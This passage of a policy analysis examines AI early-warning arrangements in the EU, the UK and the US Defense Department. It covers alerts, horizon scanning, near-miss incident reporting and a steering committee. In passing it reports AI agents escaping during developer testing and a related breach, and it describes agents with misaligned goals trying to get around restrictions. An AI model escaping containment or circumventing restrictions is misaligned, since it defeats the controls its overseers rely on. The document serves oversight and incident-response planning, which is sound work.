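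No qualified alert is publicly known to have followed. The Commission's account of the panel's next meeting, on 23 November, mentions none. The panel may still have sent one, because the regulation requires it to publish opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for secrets, but does not mention alerts by name.

An alert may have seemed unnecessary. The incidents were already in the news, so the AI Office did not need 31 scientists to report them, and adding questions to a request was faster than a vote. But because the panel used the informal route, outsiders cannot tell how serious most of its members thought the incidents were, and the two-week deadline never applied. Alerts would be most useful for a danger that the AI Office has not noticed or does not want to pursue.

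The extent of the AI Office's legal powers is also uncertain. On the day of the meeting, The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reported Virkkunen's view that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said the incidents raised questions about whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. If the Act does not cover them, the AI Office might have to close a well-supported alert because it has no power to act.

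In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups and supporters including Stuart Russell call for the AI Office to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check what companies say about themselves. The second demand seems more urgent, since the requests depend on OpenAI and Anthropic noticing all their own incidents and reporting them accurately.

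At the 23 November meeting, the panel began planning work on model evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The AI Office invited members to suggest further topics, which lets them raise signals too weak to justify an alert.

### Britain's AI scan function

The UK government promised a less formal arrangement when it accepted recommendation 32 of the 50 in the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which Matt Clifford wrote and the government published in January 2025. The recommendation was for a cross-government, technical capability for horizon scanning and market intelligence. Its staff would follow what AI could do and how people were using it, and would work with the officials responsible for AI in each of the government's "missions", its main policy goals.

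A year later, DSIT reported that it had met 38 of the 50 actions. Its progress update says that the government has set up an "AI scan function" in the Incubator for AI, a team that builds AI tools for public services. It adds only that the function "speeds up procurement by providing a single front door to companies". The update does not list which 38 actions DSIT counts as complete.

On this evidence, the scan function fulfils at most half of Recommendation 32. A contact point for suppliers can provide market intelligence, because officials who meet many companies will learn what is on sale and what may be coming soon. It might also fulfil part of the next recommendation, for partnerships with AI suppliers. But companies come to a procurement team to sell, so they have little reason to mention a dangerous ability in an unreleased model. Researchers with nothing to sell may not come at all.

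DSIT's description also leaves out the parts that would make the function a warning system: a search for weak signals, technical staff to judge them, and someone whose job is to receive the results. The function may do more than one sentence in an update can convey.

Even a complete version of Recommendation 32 would have covered only part of the problem. The plan aimed to use AI to improve public services and the economy, and the scanners' job was to find opportunities. A team with that job could easily treat a model's new hacking skills as someone else's concern. AISI does test for such skills, and the Government Office for Science scans for new technologies. The standing assessment function that researchers at the Alan Turing Institute proposed in April 2026 would be closer to a national warning team than the scan function is.

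### Incident and near-miss reports

On 12 October 2026, three days after the EU panel's special meeting, the UK Cabinet Office announced that it would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related wider rules. The aim was to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities from AI risks, including loss of control. As part of this, officials would look at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses.

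A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are useful to horizon scanners because they are usually more common than disasters and can reveal which safeguard worked. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI traced the Hugging Face breach to three conditions, and a near miss might involve only two of them. An official who read 50 near-miss reports might learn that agents often had a misaligned goal and the ability to pursue it, and that only a locked-down network had stopped them.

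Qinghua Lu, a member of that panel, points out that aviation, medicine and cyber security learned to manage risk partly through incident reporting, but warns that this may not be enough as AI agents become harder to monitor. An airline pilot usually knows about a near collision, but a company may not notice that its agent tried to get around a restriction and failed. A low number of reports could therefore mean either that agents were behaving well or that nobody was watching them closely.

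The UK government has not yet decided who would have to report, what would count as a near miss, how soon a report would be due or who would read it. It says it will work out these details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry out the measures.

Who has to report is the most important of these choices. If only hospitals, utilities and similar operators have to report, officials won't hear about an agent that escapes from a test at its developer, as happened before the Hugging Face breach. A useful scheme would cover developers as well, although the UK would struggle to enforce it against companies with no British operations. It would also need to protect those who report honestly from automatic punishment, or companies would have a reason to define near misses narrowly.

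The October announcement does more to prepare the government to act on a warning. The National Cyber Security Centre and AISI are working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Such incidents could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments are used to. In an incident that unfolds over hours, nobody will have time to agree on a threshold, so officials need to know beforehand who can order a system disconnected.

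The government is also extending two pilots in which AI helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in its own systems. Such measures are the easiest to justify, because the repairs protect against ordinary hackers even if the warnings about AI agents prove false.

### The Pentagon's steering committee

The US Congress tried to make sure that warnings about future AI reach people with the power to act. Its *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence policy law, required the Defense Secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026.

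DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes the committee's members as "top brass". Its co-chairs are the department's second-ranking civilian, the Deputy Secretary, and the country's second-ranking military officer, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The others include the second-in-command of each military service, the department's heads of acquisition, research, intelligence and finance, and the chief of its AI office. The Defense Secretary can add people from elsewhere in the department. Of the 13 posts that the law names, only the AI chief's has AI as a main responsibility, so the committee has the power that most scanning teams lack but little of their expertise.

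It must write a policy for evaluating and adopting AI more advanced than any that now exists, including artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It must analyse forecasts of how these systems might arrive, covering AI agents, new kinds of chip and the infrastructure such AI would need. It must also assess what US adversaries may do with AI, prepare defences, and plan how commanders could override an AI system. The law also requires measurable goals to guide spending.

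The committee must meet at least once every three months, and the Deputy Secretary must send its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027. The committee will be dissolved at the end of that year. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it may meet only three or four times before the findings are due. They also note that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, so its busy members may pass the work to subordinates with less authority.

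There is no public evidence that the committee has met. By 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no evidence that the Pentagon had set it up on time, and none seems to have appeared since. The law does not require the Pentagon to announce the committee's meetings, so it may well have met in private.

Outsiders also have less information about who leads the Pentagon's AI office, now called the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office has cut its public list of leaders to two names. An anonymous source told Vincent that several senior posts were empty. If the source is right, the one committee member who runs an AI office may have fewer people to help with the report.

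In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a briefing on the committee within 60 days. Banks wrote that the Chinese company DeepSeek had caught much of the national security community by surprise (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). He suggested that the committee ask how well the US can predict, before Chinese models are released, what they will do. He also asked which indicators, such as electricity use, cooling or chip shipments, would reveal a secret AI project.

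These questions suit a warning system because they lead to specific things to watch. Banks also wanted the committee to tell the intelligence agencies what it needed to know, and to make sure the answers shaped strategy and investment. Intelligence analysts would then have a named customer, which many horizon scanners lack.

Congress could have made progress easier to check. The same law created a team to assess the AI models that the Pentagon uses, and required the department to brief Congress within 30 days of each major milestone. With a similar rule for the steering committee, Congress would have known by May whether the committee existed. Without one, the first firm test will be the report, because the law requires the Deputy Secretary to publish the unclassified part. The report should include indicators with thresholds and name the office that must act when the Pentagon observes one.
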